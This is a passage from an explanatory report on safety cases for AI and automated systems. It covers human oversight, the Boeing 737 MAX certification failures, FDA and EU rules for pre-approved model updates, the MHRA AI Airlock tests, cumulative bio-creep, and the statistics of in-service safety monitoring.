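The car has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls within the last 30 seconds. A request to take over must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds from the request before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. The technical service that tests the car checks these functions as part of approval.

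These tests show that the car gives a clear warning and can stop by itself. They don't show how many drivers would take over within ten seconds or how well they would then drive, which is much harder to establish on a test track. The arrangement fails if the system doesn't detect that it has reached its limits, because then it makes no takeover request. The stroke tool has the same gap, since it could flag a blurred scan for a doctor to read at once but can't flag a stroke it hasn't detected.

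### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to respond correctly to a fault within seconds. The fault was in conventional software, not AI, but the case is a clear example of what can happen when nobody properly tests such an assumption.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A false high reading would make MCAS push the nose down when it shouldn't.

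Boeing assumed that pilots would treat this as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a memorised procedure that ends with switching off the electric motor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. An international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

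Boeing had evidence against the assumption before it built the aircraft. In a simulator session in 2012, one test pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". They were flying a tightening turn, which is harder than an ordinary climb, but an engineer asked at the time whether Boeing should assume that not all pilots would recognise the fault quickly enough. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

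Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this rating assumed the pilots would respond in time. The rating determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training would be. A higher rating would have made it much harder to justify relying on a single sensor.

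Boeing tested the rating with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor failure behind it. On a real flight, a false reading from the sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem the test pilots faced.

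In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and kept its "major" rating. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who didn't know about the change agreed, so most MAX pilots did not know the system existed. In June, a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to trim the aircraft. Boeing's reviewers discussed repeated activation and decided no redesign was necessary.

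The FAA lets Boeing employees called authorised representatives carry out some checks on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. At first it kept approval of the two safety analyses relevant to MCAS. It accepted one in December 2016 and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

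At least four authorised representatives had written, reviewed, approved or received the documents that mentioned the ten-second response. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The chief engineer of the MAX programme, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he had not known about the ten-second result, the single sensor or the possibility of repeated activation. The information that would have refuted the claim never reached anyone who was independent of Boeing and able to withhold approval.

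On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 aboard. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew eventually switched off the motor and landed safely. The flight data show how the assumptions failed at each step.

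| Step | What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Pilots would readily see or feel the stabiliser moving | It moved while other warnings competed for their attention |
| Understand | They would recognise a runaway stabiliser | The stabiliser moved in bursts of about ten seconds, and none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed |
| Decide | They would follow the memorised procedure | The Lion Air accident crew countered more than 20 activations by trimming the nose back up instead |
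| Means | The controls and cut-out switches would be enough | The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column |
| Act in time | About four seconds | Each time a pilot corrected the trim, MCAS could start again five seconds later |

The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had told pilots to use the cut-out switches, but better information alone did not save them. The data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cut-out position about half a minute before the crash, and that MCAS activated again.

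In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It made seven recommendations, asking the FAA to require Boeing to reconsider the MAX assessments with every possible alert included, require the same of the makers of all other American-certified airliners, and notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, and then build those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts occur together, and eventually make such systems compulsory. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for better ways to determine how people respond to failures.

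Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) describes an unfinished FAA review that agreed, but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty. An assessor who checks compliance can therefore be right about every item and still miss a false claim about how people will react. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use two sensors, so that it relied less on the pilots.

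### Do oversight requirements give false comfort?

Ben Green gave the best-known version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement makes it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm. The overseer also becomes a convenient person to blame. A developer who can write "a doctor reviews every scan" has less reason to improve the tool, and a regulator has less reason to ask how often it is wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case objected to a similar reliance on ordinary workplace oversight.

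Confidence that people can override the system may become less justified over time. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", which argues that people who hand over routine work lose practice but still have to step in when the machine fails. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) applies the point to pathologists, who may gradually become less able to recognise the AI's errors as they examine fewer samples themselves.

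Imperfect oversight can still be better than none. In the knee study, the AI alone was wrong in about 9% of readings and the clinicians alone in about 13%, but together they were wrong in under 4%. Removing the clinicians would have more than doubled the errors. This is a reason to keep overseers, but not to credit them with more than they achieve. A safety case can honestly assume that oversight reduces errors by a factor of 2.5 if there is evidence for that figure, but not that the doctor will catch every error.

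Defenders of Article 14 can also argue that the law already requires more than a person's presence. Bauer notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output. Green's own proposal goes further, requiring public bodies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. If regulators insisted on such evidence, the objection would be much weaker. At present, much of what Article 14 requires depends on unfinished standards.

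Finally, a hospital may keep a doctor involved for reasons other than catching errors. A patient can ask the doctor to explain a decision, and the doctor can answer for it. This is valuable even if the doctor rarely corrects the tool, but it supports a claim about accountability and doesn't reduce the number of missed strokes. The developer should argue that claim separately from the claim that doctors catch the tool's errors. The hospital can also protect the doctors' skill by having them read some scans each week with the tool switched off.

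## Approving changes before they are made

A safety case covers the version of a system that the developer tested. Suppose the developer of the stroke tool retrains the model on thousands of new scans. The new version may well find more strokes, but nobody has assessed it. If every retraining required a full new assessment, the developer would rarely update the tool and would leave known faults in place. Without any reassessment, though, the safety case would soon describe software that the hospital no longer runs. Some regulators therefore approve changes in advance, once the developer has stated what it intends to change and which tests each new version must pass.

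### Which evidence survives a change

| Change | Example for the stroke tool | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned update | The developer retrains the model on new scans | The hazard analysis; the labelled test scans; the check that a doctor can dismiss a flag | Error rates, overall and by subgroup; the study of doctors, if the tool now misses different strokes |
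| Continuous learning | The model adjusts itself after each confirmed diagnosis | Tests of parts outside the model, such as the 30-minute timer | Every result about the model, after every adjustment |
| Supplier's update | The developer built the tool on another company's image model, which that company replaces | The developer's own test scans and pass marks | All test results, and anything the developer inferred from the old model's design |
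| New tools or uses | The hospital scans children, or lets the tool order a second scan | The check that the software loses no scans | The hazard analysis, and evidence of accuracy, fairness and override in the new use |
| Drift | The hospital's patients grow older | Everything about how the software works | Evidence that the test scans still resemble the hospital's scans |

After most changes to the model, a developer can reuse the labelled test scans but not the earlier results. If they retrain the model on extra scans of women, for example, they cannot assume that the miss rate for men is unchanged.

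A supplier's update is harder to manage than the developer's own, because the developer may not choose its timing or learn exactly what changed. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, recommends controlling versions of data, third-party code and AI development tools as well as the developer's own software. Nobody can submit drift for approval, because it happens without anyone deciding to make a change, and only monitoring can reveal it.

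### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a maker normally needs a new authorisation before it significantly changes a medical device. An exception is available if the maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its marketing application, and FDA reviews the two together. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA suggested the idea for machine learning in 2019, and Congress wrote change plans into law in 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is an August 2025 version of a document first finalised in December 2024.

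A plan has three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists each change the maker intends to make and the performance it expects. It also states whether the device will update automatically and whether every site will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria, release the update and inform users.
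3. The **impact assessment** compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do in combination.

As the independent assessor under this arrangement, FDA examines the tests before the maker runs them, but it does not normally see the results before an update reaches patients. The maker decides whether its own update has passed and keeps records that FDA can inspect later. A vague pass criterion is therefore a bigger problem in a change plan than in an ordinary application, where a reviewer can look at the results and object.

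### A plan for the stroke tool

Suppose the developer wants permission for two changes. It will retrain the model on new scans of adults in emergency departments, without altering the model's structure, and it will adjust the image processing to suit two named scanners. Two specialists will label each new scan, and an outside laboratory will hold the test scans so that the developer cannot train on them. Each new version has to pass these checks:

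| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Missed strokes, all patients | The test rules out a miss rate more than two percentage points above the original version's |
| Missed strokes in women, men, patients over 75 and younger patients | The same limit for each group |
| Gap between women and men, and between older and younger patients | No more than three percentage points |
| False alarms | No more than a tenth above the original version's |
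| Smaller groups, such as women over 75 | A specialist reviews every stroke that the original version found and the new one missed |

The laboratory can run both versions on the same scans, which takes fewer strokes than comparing two groups of patients. Only the strokes on which the versions disagree affect the result. If the versions are equally good but disagree on a share d of strokes, the number of strokes needed to rule out a loss larger than m is approximately

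n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Here 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to an 80% chance of success. With d at 4% and m at two percentage points, n is about 620. The separate limits for women and men require 620 strokes in each group, or 1,240 altogether. A hospital with 200 strokes a year would take about six years to collect them, so the laboratory needs scans from many hospitals.

An update can meet the limit for each group and still fail the limit on the gap between them. Suppose it cuts missed strokes in men from 6% to 3% and leaves the rate in women at 8%. Neither group is worse off, but the gap grows from two percentage points to five, and the fairness claim becomes false. Blocking the update would leave some men untreated because their strokes were missed, while releasing it would break the hospital safety committee's limit. The developer should not settle this alone after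 seeing the results. The plan could require the developer to send such cases back to the committee and hold the update until the committee and the regulator agree on a new limit.

Several other changes fall outside the plan, however well the new version performs:

- use on children, or on a different type of scan
- detection of another condition, such as a tumour
- treatment before a doctor has read the scan
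- removal of scans from the queue
- replacement of the underlying model with one of a different design.

All except the last alter what the tool is for or what the doctor does. A new design might serve the same purpose, but the developer's evidence about how far retraining shifts the results came from the old design.

### Planned changes in EU law and aviation

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

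This resembles the American rule but requires less detail. The documentation must describe the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, but the Act doesn't require a protocol with pass marks. A provider could write a plan broad enough to cover almost any change. A notified body could reject such a plan for the stroke tool, but most providers of hiring, education and credit systems assess their own systems, so they would also approve their own plans.

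Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, whose training has ended, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of the same year covers models that the developer froze before approval and excludes learning in operation. The developer can still collect flight data and train a new version on the ground, which then goes through approval as a design change. This slows improvements but gives the assessor a fixed version to examine.

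### What the AI Airlock tested

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried out change plans in the AI Airlock, a programme where it works with developers on unresolved regulatory questions. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and involved seven products, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Work on three of them focused on change plans and monitoring. The developers reported their own findings in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published in July.

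The most informative tests came from NHS England, which is developing a program that uses a large language model to summarise hospital notes. NHS England drafted a change plan covering the prompts (the standing instructions to the model), the reference material and the underlying model. It then made some of these changes and measured the effects on synthetic patient notes.

In one test, NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had expected the new summaries to be significantly more complete and better grounded in the notes, with no measure significantly worse. They were more complete and more concise but less readable, and groundedness did not change significantly. Applied strictly, these criteria would have blocked the update. NHS England concluded that automated measures can detect a change of model but people must judge what the differences mean. Readability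 may matter less than completeness, but a developer has not committed to a criterion if it can reinterpret the criterion after failing it.

The measurements were also unreliable. Another language model scored the summaries, and nobody had calibrated its scores against those of clinicians. When NHS England ran the same notes through the whole process 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely.

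Small edits to the prompt also had measurable effects. A few sentences telling the model it was a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, while telling it that it was an administrative assistant made them more readable. NHS England suggests that prompt edits may need the same version control and testing as a change of model.

In a third test, NHS England introduced an unfamiliar disease halfway through four weeks of notes to see whether the measures would signal that the program needed an update. They did not, because the model inferred enough from context to write a plausible summary, and the model that scored it had the same gap in its knowledge. The measures responded only after the researchers removed symptoms and other context from the notes. If a plan permits a correction only after such a signal, the correction may come too late.

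The other two products contributed proposals rather than test results. Eye2Gene predicts from eye scans whether a patient has an inherited retinal disease and which gene is responsible. Its screening model was 93% accurate on independent data, and the developer proposed a plan that would allow updates as long as accuracy stayed between 70% and 98%. Accuracy could therefore fall by 23 percentage points and still be within the plan's limits. Workshop participants thought the plan was underdeveloped, particularly on how the developer would make decisions.

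DeepX Health, which makes a tool for assessing suspicious skin lesions, asked whether a plan could permit retraining if the tool proved less accurate on darker skin. Participants supported this in principle, provided that the developer set performance limits beforehand and did not change the tool's purpose. They were wary of training on synthetic data, which can amplify bias. DeepX also asked whether a plan could gradually remove the clinician who confirms the tool's output, but the case study did not resolve this. Removing the clinician might need no change to the model, but it could put the device in a higher risk class.

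That example supports MHRA's main conclusion on the subject, that the technical type of a change does not determine how significant it is. The regulator also has to consider the tool's clinical role, its autonomy and the people who use it. NHS England thought some replacements of a language model might fit within a plan, but participants in a February workshop thought most would not, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

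The Airlock shows that developers can write workable plans, but not that the plans keep patients safe. NHS England's tests used no real patient notes and no clinicians working under time pressure. MHRA published draft British regulations on medical devices on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The regulations would introduce formal change plans, but only for products that an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, oversees. NHS England intends to certify its summarising program itself, in the lowest risk class, so the program with the Airlock's most thoroughly tested plan would fall outside the new rules and no approved body would review its updates.

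### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advises the British government, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September. The Commission argued that AI models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating" to remain safe, and that current rules make this difficult. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants the MHRA to provide clear ways to manage and authorise changes before they are made.

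The Commission also proposed staged authorisation. A new product would first go to hospitals that could show they were ready to use AI safely, under extra controls, while the maker gathered the evidence for full authorisation. This would suit changes whose effects are hard to predict, because any problem would first affect patients at a few well-prepared hospitals. The Commission also suggested that some products whose makers now classify them as lowest-risk may need more oversight than registration. That could close the gap affecting NHS England's program.

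The Commission agreed at a meeting in March on the need to consider how to build monitoring into change plans (*Summary minutes*, 2026). The Airlock reached much the same view, but the two views are not independent, because MHRA hosts the Commission and shared the Airlock's findings with it. The recommendations are not binding, and the government has said it will respond separately.

### How acceptable updates add up

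Suppose each version of the stroke tool is allowed to miss up to two percentage points more strokes than the version before it. The original finds 94% of strokes. If six updates each use the full allowance, the tool ends up finding 82%. At a hospital with 200 strokes a year, that is 36 missed strokes instead of 12, although every update met its limit.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last. Statistical testing slows the process but does not stop it. In the test with 620 strokes, a version that is truly two points worse than its predecessor has only a 5% chance of passing, but one that is truly one point worse passes about a third of the time. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and the tests are independent, there is a 64%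 chance that at least one gets through.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated long series of updates under different approval rules. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that did not limit the error rate over the whole series. The researchers also designed two rules that limit errors across the series. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad. Both controlled bio-creep without substantially reducing approvals of beneficial updates.

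These guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees no longer hold when the data shift, which is often why a developer wants to update. It also notes that developers may change how they produce updates in response to earlier results.

A simple safeguard is to compare every new version with a fixed reference, usually the original version. If no version may be more than two points worse than the original, six updates can lose at most two points in total, apart from test errors. The plan for the stroke tool works this way. The developer could also compare each update with the latest version, so that it cannot undo an improvement patients already benefit from.

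Approving changes in advance uses up test data. If the laboratory tests every version on the same scans, the developer gradually learns which versions do well on them, even without seeing the scans. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions that each truly find 92% of strokes. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 94% on 620 strokes by luck, which is enough to hide a two-point loss. Retrained versions of one model make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it always favours the developer.

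| Way of testing ten updates | Strokes needed for the overall check |
|---|---|
| New scans for every update | 6,200 |
| Same scans, with the 5% error rate divided among ten tests | 1,170 |
| Same scans, with no correction | 620 |

Dividing the error rate is much cheaper than collecting new scans, but it works fully only if earlier results do not influence later versions. The laboratory can limit that influence by reporting only whether a version passed and by counting every attempt, including failed ones.

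Old test scans also become less representative as scanners and patients change. MHRA's workshop participants recognised that a developer may have to renew its test data, but that doing so changes the agreed reference point. For the stroke tool, the laboratory can avoid much of this problem by keeping the original version of the software and running it on the new scans alongside the latest version. It can then compare the latest version with the original's results on the same scans instead of with an old score. This doesn't work if the tool depends on a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

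Successive updates can erode the stroke tool's accuracy, and they can also make doctors much less likely to disagree with it. One update might make the tool's flags more prominent, another might hide its confidence score, and a third might add a click to the override. Each could seem harmless on its own. An assessor should therefore sometimes repeat the study of doctors against the original arrangement, even if no single update seems to call for it.

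### How far advance approval can reach

The best argument for advance approval is that waiting for a full review of every change can also harm patients. If the stroke tool turns out to miss more strokes in women over 75, a developer with an approved plan can retrain it, test it and release the correction. MHRA warns that without such a plan, known differences between groups may persist because developers have no quick way to correct them.

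The drawback is that the regulator doesn't see the results before a change is made, and the maker has a commercial interest in passing its own tests. Having an outside laboratory run the tests and send the results to the regulator would solve much of this problem. It would cost more than self-assessment but far less than a new application for each update.

A harder problem is that a plan can cover only what its authors foresaw. The regulator needs to know what the developer will change, how far the change can go and which measures would reveal any harm. Retraining the stroke tool on similar scans meets these conditions fairly well. Replacing a language model often doesn't, since the new model may differ in ways that nobody thought to measure. NHS England noticed the loss of readability only because it already had a readability score.

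Continuous learning is the hardest case for approving changes in advance. A regulator could approve the method of learning and set limits on it, but checking each new version of the stroke tool requires at least 620 stroke cases. A model that adjusted itself every day would have changed more than 1,000 times before one hospital had seen that many. The developer could instead collect data continuously and release tested updates once or twice a year, which has little disadvantage if strokes look much the same from month to month. For a system that has to respond to rapid change, such as one that detects new kinds of fraud, waiting could do more harm than good.

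When a change falls outside the plan, the developer needs a new assessment. If the safety case is well structured, the assessor can concentrate on the claims that depend on the changed part. To limit the damage when a planned change has an unforeseen effect, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one for several weeks, introduce it in one department first and keep the old version ready. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that a plan should define when to go back to an earlier version. They also warned that returning to work without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have adapted to it.

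An assessor can test a plan as well as read it. Before approving the stroke tool's plan, the assessor could ask the developer to train a deliberately bad version of the tool, for example without any scans of older women, and run the plan's checks on it. If that version passes, the checks are too weak. NHS England's experiment with the unfamiliar disease did something similar and exposed a weakness that few readers of the plan would have spotted.

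The approval can also expire. MHRA's workshop participants strongly agreed that developers and regulators must consider cumulative change explicitly, but they did not settle when a series of updates amounts to a new product. For the stroke tool, a regulator could end the approval after five updates or two years, whichever came first, and then review the whole safety case. Any such limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would ensure that someone outside the company regularly compared the tool in use with the version the regulator first approved.

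## Keeping the safety case true while the system is in use

An approved change plan covers only the changes a developer intends to make. The stroke tool's safety case can also become false without any change to the software, if the patients become older on average or the doctors start to rely on the flags. To detect this, the hospital has to measure what happens in use and compare it with the safety case's assumptions.

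### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured while the system is in use. If it crosses a set threshold, a claim in the safety case may be false. Ordinary performance figures are not tied to a claim in this way. For example, the hospital may want its doctors to read scans faster, but a slow week contradicts the safety case only if the case assumed a maximum wait. Each indicator also needs an owner with the authority to act, and a response that the hospital agreed on before it saw any data.

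| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses few strokes | Share of unflagged scans that turn out to show a stroke | No more than 1% | Head of the stroke service | Read scans in order of arrival until the developer has explained the rise |
| The hospital's scans resemble the test scans | Share of scans from scanner models absent from the test set | No more than 2% | Radiology manager | Switch the tool off for those scanners |
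| The tool works about equally well for women and men | Gap in the share of strokes missed | No more than 3 percentage points | Hospital safety committee | Have doctors read the worse-served group's scans first |
| Doctors catch the tool's misses | Share of planted strokes that doctors find | At least 75% | Clinical director | Change the shifts, and claim less for the doctors in the safety case |

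The share of strokes missed is a lagging indicator, because it measures failures that have already happened. The share of scans from unfamiliar scanners is a leading indicator, because it can cross its threshold before the tool has missed any strokes. However, it shows only that the tool might be getting worse.

Agreeing in advance how to respond to a breach makes it harder to explain the breach away. When NHS England's new summaries failed one of its own criteria, NHS England could reasonably argue that the criterion mattered less than it had thought. A hospital that has come to depend on the stroke tool would be tempted to make similar arguments.

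### From dynamic safety cases to frontier AI

Engineers write most of a safety case before the system enters service, so it rests on predictions that later experience may contradict. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a continuing cycle in which engineers identify the assumptions they are least sure of, monitor them, analyse how the data affect confidence in the argument, and respond by changing the system or the safety case.

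In 2020 the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It calls for a safety case, safety performance indicators attached to the case's claims, and an independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a required level of safety. Suppose a car's safety case assumes that its cameras lose track of a pedestrian in no more than one encounter in 1,000. If the fleet's records show three in 1,000, the assumption is false, even if no car has hit anyone.

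Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted this approach in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed software that monitors the indicators, finds the claims that a breach affects and prompts people to revise them. Their example was a safety case for the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

A claim in a safety case can become false even if the model doesn't change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that its risks change with the prompts and surrounding software. They also note that many AI systems have no certified predecessor, so developers often argue only that the new system is no worse than what it replaced. That comparison is hard to keep up to date. For example, once a hospital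 uses an AI tool to check every scan for strokes, it no longer has recent figures for how its doctors would do without the tool.

Lee and colleagues offer four reusable patterns for safety cases. One of them, continuous evolution, deals with updates and redeployment. Claims are linked to live measurements, and each round of design or testing updates the safety case automatically. Three proposed tools would support this. A Builder would assemble the case from risk assessments, test results and monitoring. A Validator would help a government body or accredited third party check that the case is complete, the evidence is authentic and the controls still work. A Registry would store verified versions so that overseers could trace what had changed.

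If the stroke tool's developer retrained the model, the Builder could replace the old error rates overnight. It could also mark the study of doctors as out of date, but only if a person had recorded that the study depended on which strokes the tool missed.

### How long a doubled error rate goes unnoticed

An indicator is useful only if it crosses its threshold soon enough for someone to act. The hospital has about 1,800 unflagged scans a year, so at the 1% threshold the tool would miss 18 strokes, or 9% of the 200 the hospital sees. That is just within the claimed limit of 10%. At 2% the tool would miss 36 strokes, or 18%, and the claim would be false.

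Suppose specialists check 20 randomly chosen unflagged scans a week against a reliable later diagnosis. The number of cases needed to tell the two rates apart is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the assumed rate of 1% and p₁ is the higher rate of 2%. The constants again allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, but the test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a rise. It requires about 790 cases, or 40 weeks. The hospital would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more missed strokes among them, compared with about eight expected at the 1% rate.

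Over those 40 weeks the tool would miss about 28 strokes among all the unflagged scans, twice as many as at the 1% rate. The alarm would still have a one in five chance of not sounding.

| Error rate after the change | Cases with a known outcome | Time at 20 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,830 | 141 weeks |
| 2% | 790 | 40 weeks |
| 3% | 240 | 12 weeks |

Checking every unflagged scan would shorten the 40 weeks to about 23. Ten hospitals that each checked 20 scans a week could pool their results and finish in four weeks. But pooling works only if the problem affects all of them. If the rate doubled at one hospital and stayed at 1% at the other nine, the pooled rate would be 1.1%, and the alarm would probably not go off.

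The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests once, at the end. If someone checks the running total every week and raises the alarm whenever it seems high, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. Factory engineers have long used a running score, called a cumulative sum, to avoid this problem. For the stroke tool, each missed stroke would add 0.69 to the score and each correct result would subtract 0.01. These are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios for a rate of 2% against 1%. The score never drops below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a height fixed in advance. This method can catch a sudden, large rise quickly, but a rise from 1% to 2% would still take hundreds of cases to detect.

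### Late, missing and biased outcomes

The estimate of 40 weeks depends on learning the true outcome of every case immediately. Hospitals rarely do.

| What the hospital learns | Effect on the 1% indicator |
|---|---|
| Every outcome, immediately | Detects a rise to 2% in 40 weeks |
| Every outcome, after 12 weeks | Detects it in 52 weeks |
| A random half of the outcomes | Detects it in 80 weeks |
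| Half of the missed strokes, and every other outcome | A true rate of 2% looks like 1% |
| Every missed stroke, and half of the other outcomes | A true rate of 1% looks like 2% |

Delays and random gaps in the data make a problem slower to detect, but biased data can hide it permanently. If the tool and the doctor both miss a stroke, the patient may go home and later collapse in another city, where no one reports the diagnosis to the first hospital. The first hospital then has no record of the missed strokes it is trying to count, and collecting more data of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. The hospital would do better to trace every patient in a small random sample.

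The opposite bias arises if the hospital counts only patients who come back. People who are recovering well have less reason to return, so the tool looks worse than it is. Staff who investigate a few of the resulting alarms and find nothing wrong may begin to ignore them.

The tool can also influence the outcome data. A specialist who knows that it did not flag a scan may look less carefully, miss what the tool missed, and record the tool's error as a correct result. Specialists should therefore check scans without seeing the tool's output.

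### Why fairness and override are harder to monitor

Half of the 20 weekly cases come from women, so the hospital would need 80 weeks to notice that the error rate for women had doubled. A subgroup with 5% of the patients would contribute one case a week, so noticing the same doubling there would take 15 years. It would take almost nine years even if specialists checked every unflagged scan from that subgroup. To tell an error rate of 1% in men from 2% in women, the hospital would need about 1,820 cases of each sex, which would take three and a half years to check. The developer may well have replaced the tool by then.

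The outcome data may be biased by subgroup too. If doctors mistake strokes for migraines more often in women than in men, women's strokes are less likely to enter the records, and the indicator will understate the gap. Leading indicators can give some earlier warning. For example, the hospital could compare image quality across age groups every week, since that doesn't require knowing who had a stroke.

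Override is harder to monitor because 12 missed strokes a year give doctors few chances to catch one. The hospital would need about 21 months to notice that doctors' success rate had fallen from three in four to one in two. Meanwhile, its records could overstate the rate. If doctors catch six of the 12 and the hospital later learns of only two of the other six, its records will show that doctors caught six out of eight, which is the 75% that the safety case claims.

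If doctors override the tool less often than last year, the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it. The hospital can tell more clearly by planting old scans in the queue, because it knows which ones show a stroke and can choose how many to plant.

### UN Regulation No. 185

The law will soon require makers of self-driving vehicles to monitor them. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises the United Nations rules of 24 June 2026, which consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and it does not bind makers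 until a country writes it into national law.

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to governments on 30 July as a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, and it would take effect the same day, around 30 January 2027. The official guidance on interpreting both texts is due for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so authorities may have to begin without it.

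Both texts require a maker to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The maker must also have a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. The table shows how the main duties are divided. Some of the detail comes from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's comments (2026) on the January draft of the global text. The Alliance's members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States.

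| Subject | The maker | The authority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Runs it for the vehicle's whole life and extends it to suppliers | Audits it |
| Test environments | Shows that its simulations and other tests are credible | Assesses them |
| Safety case | Sets out claims, arguments and evidence, and has the case independently reviewed | Assesses the case before deployment |
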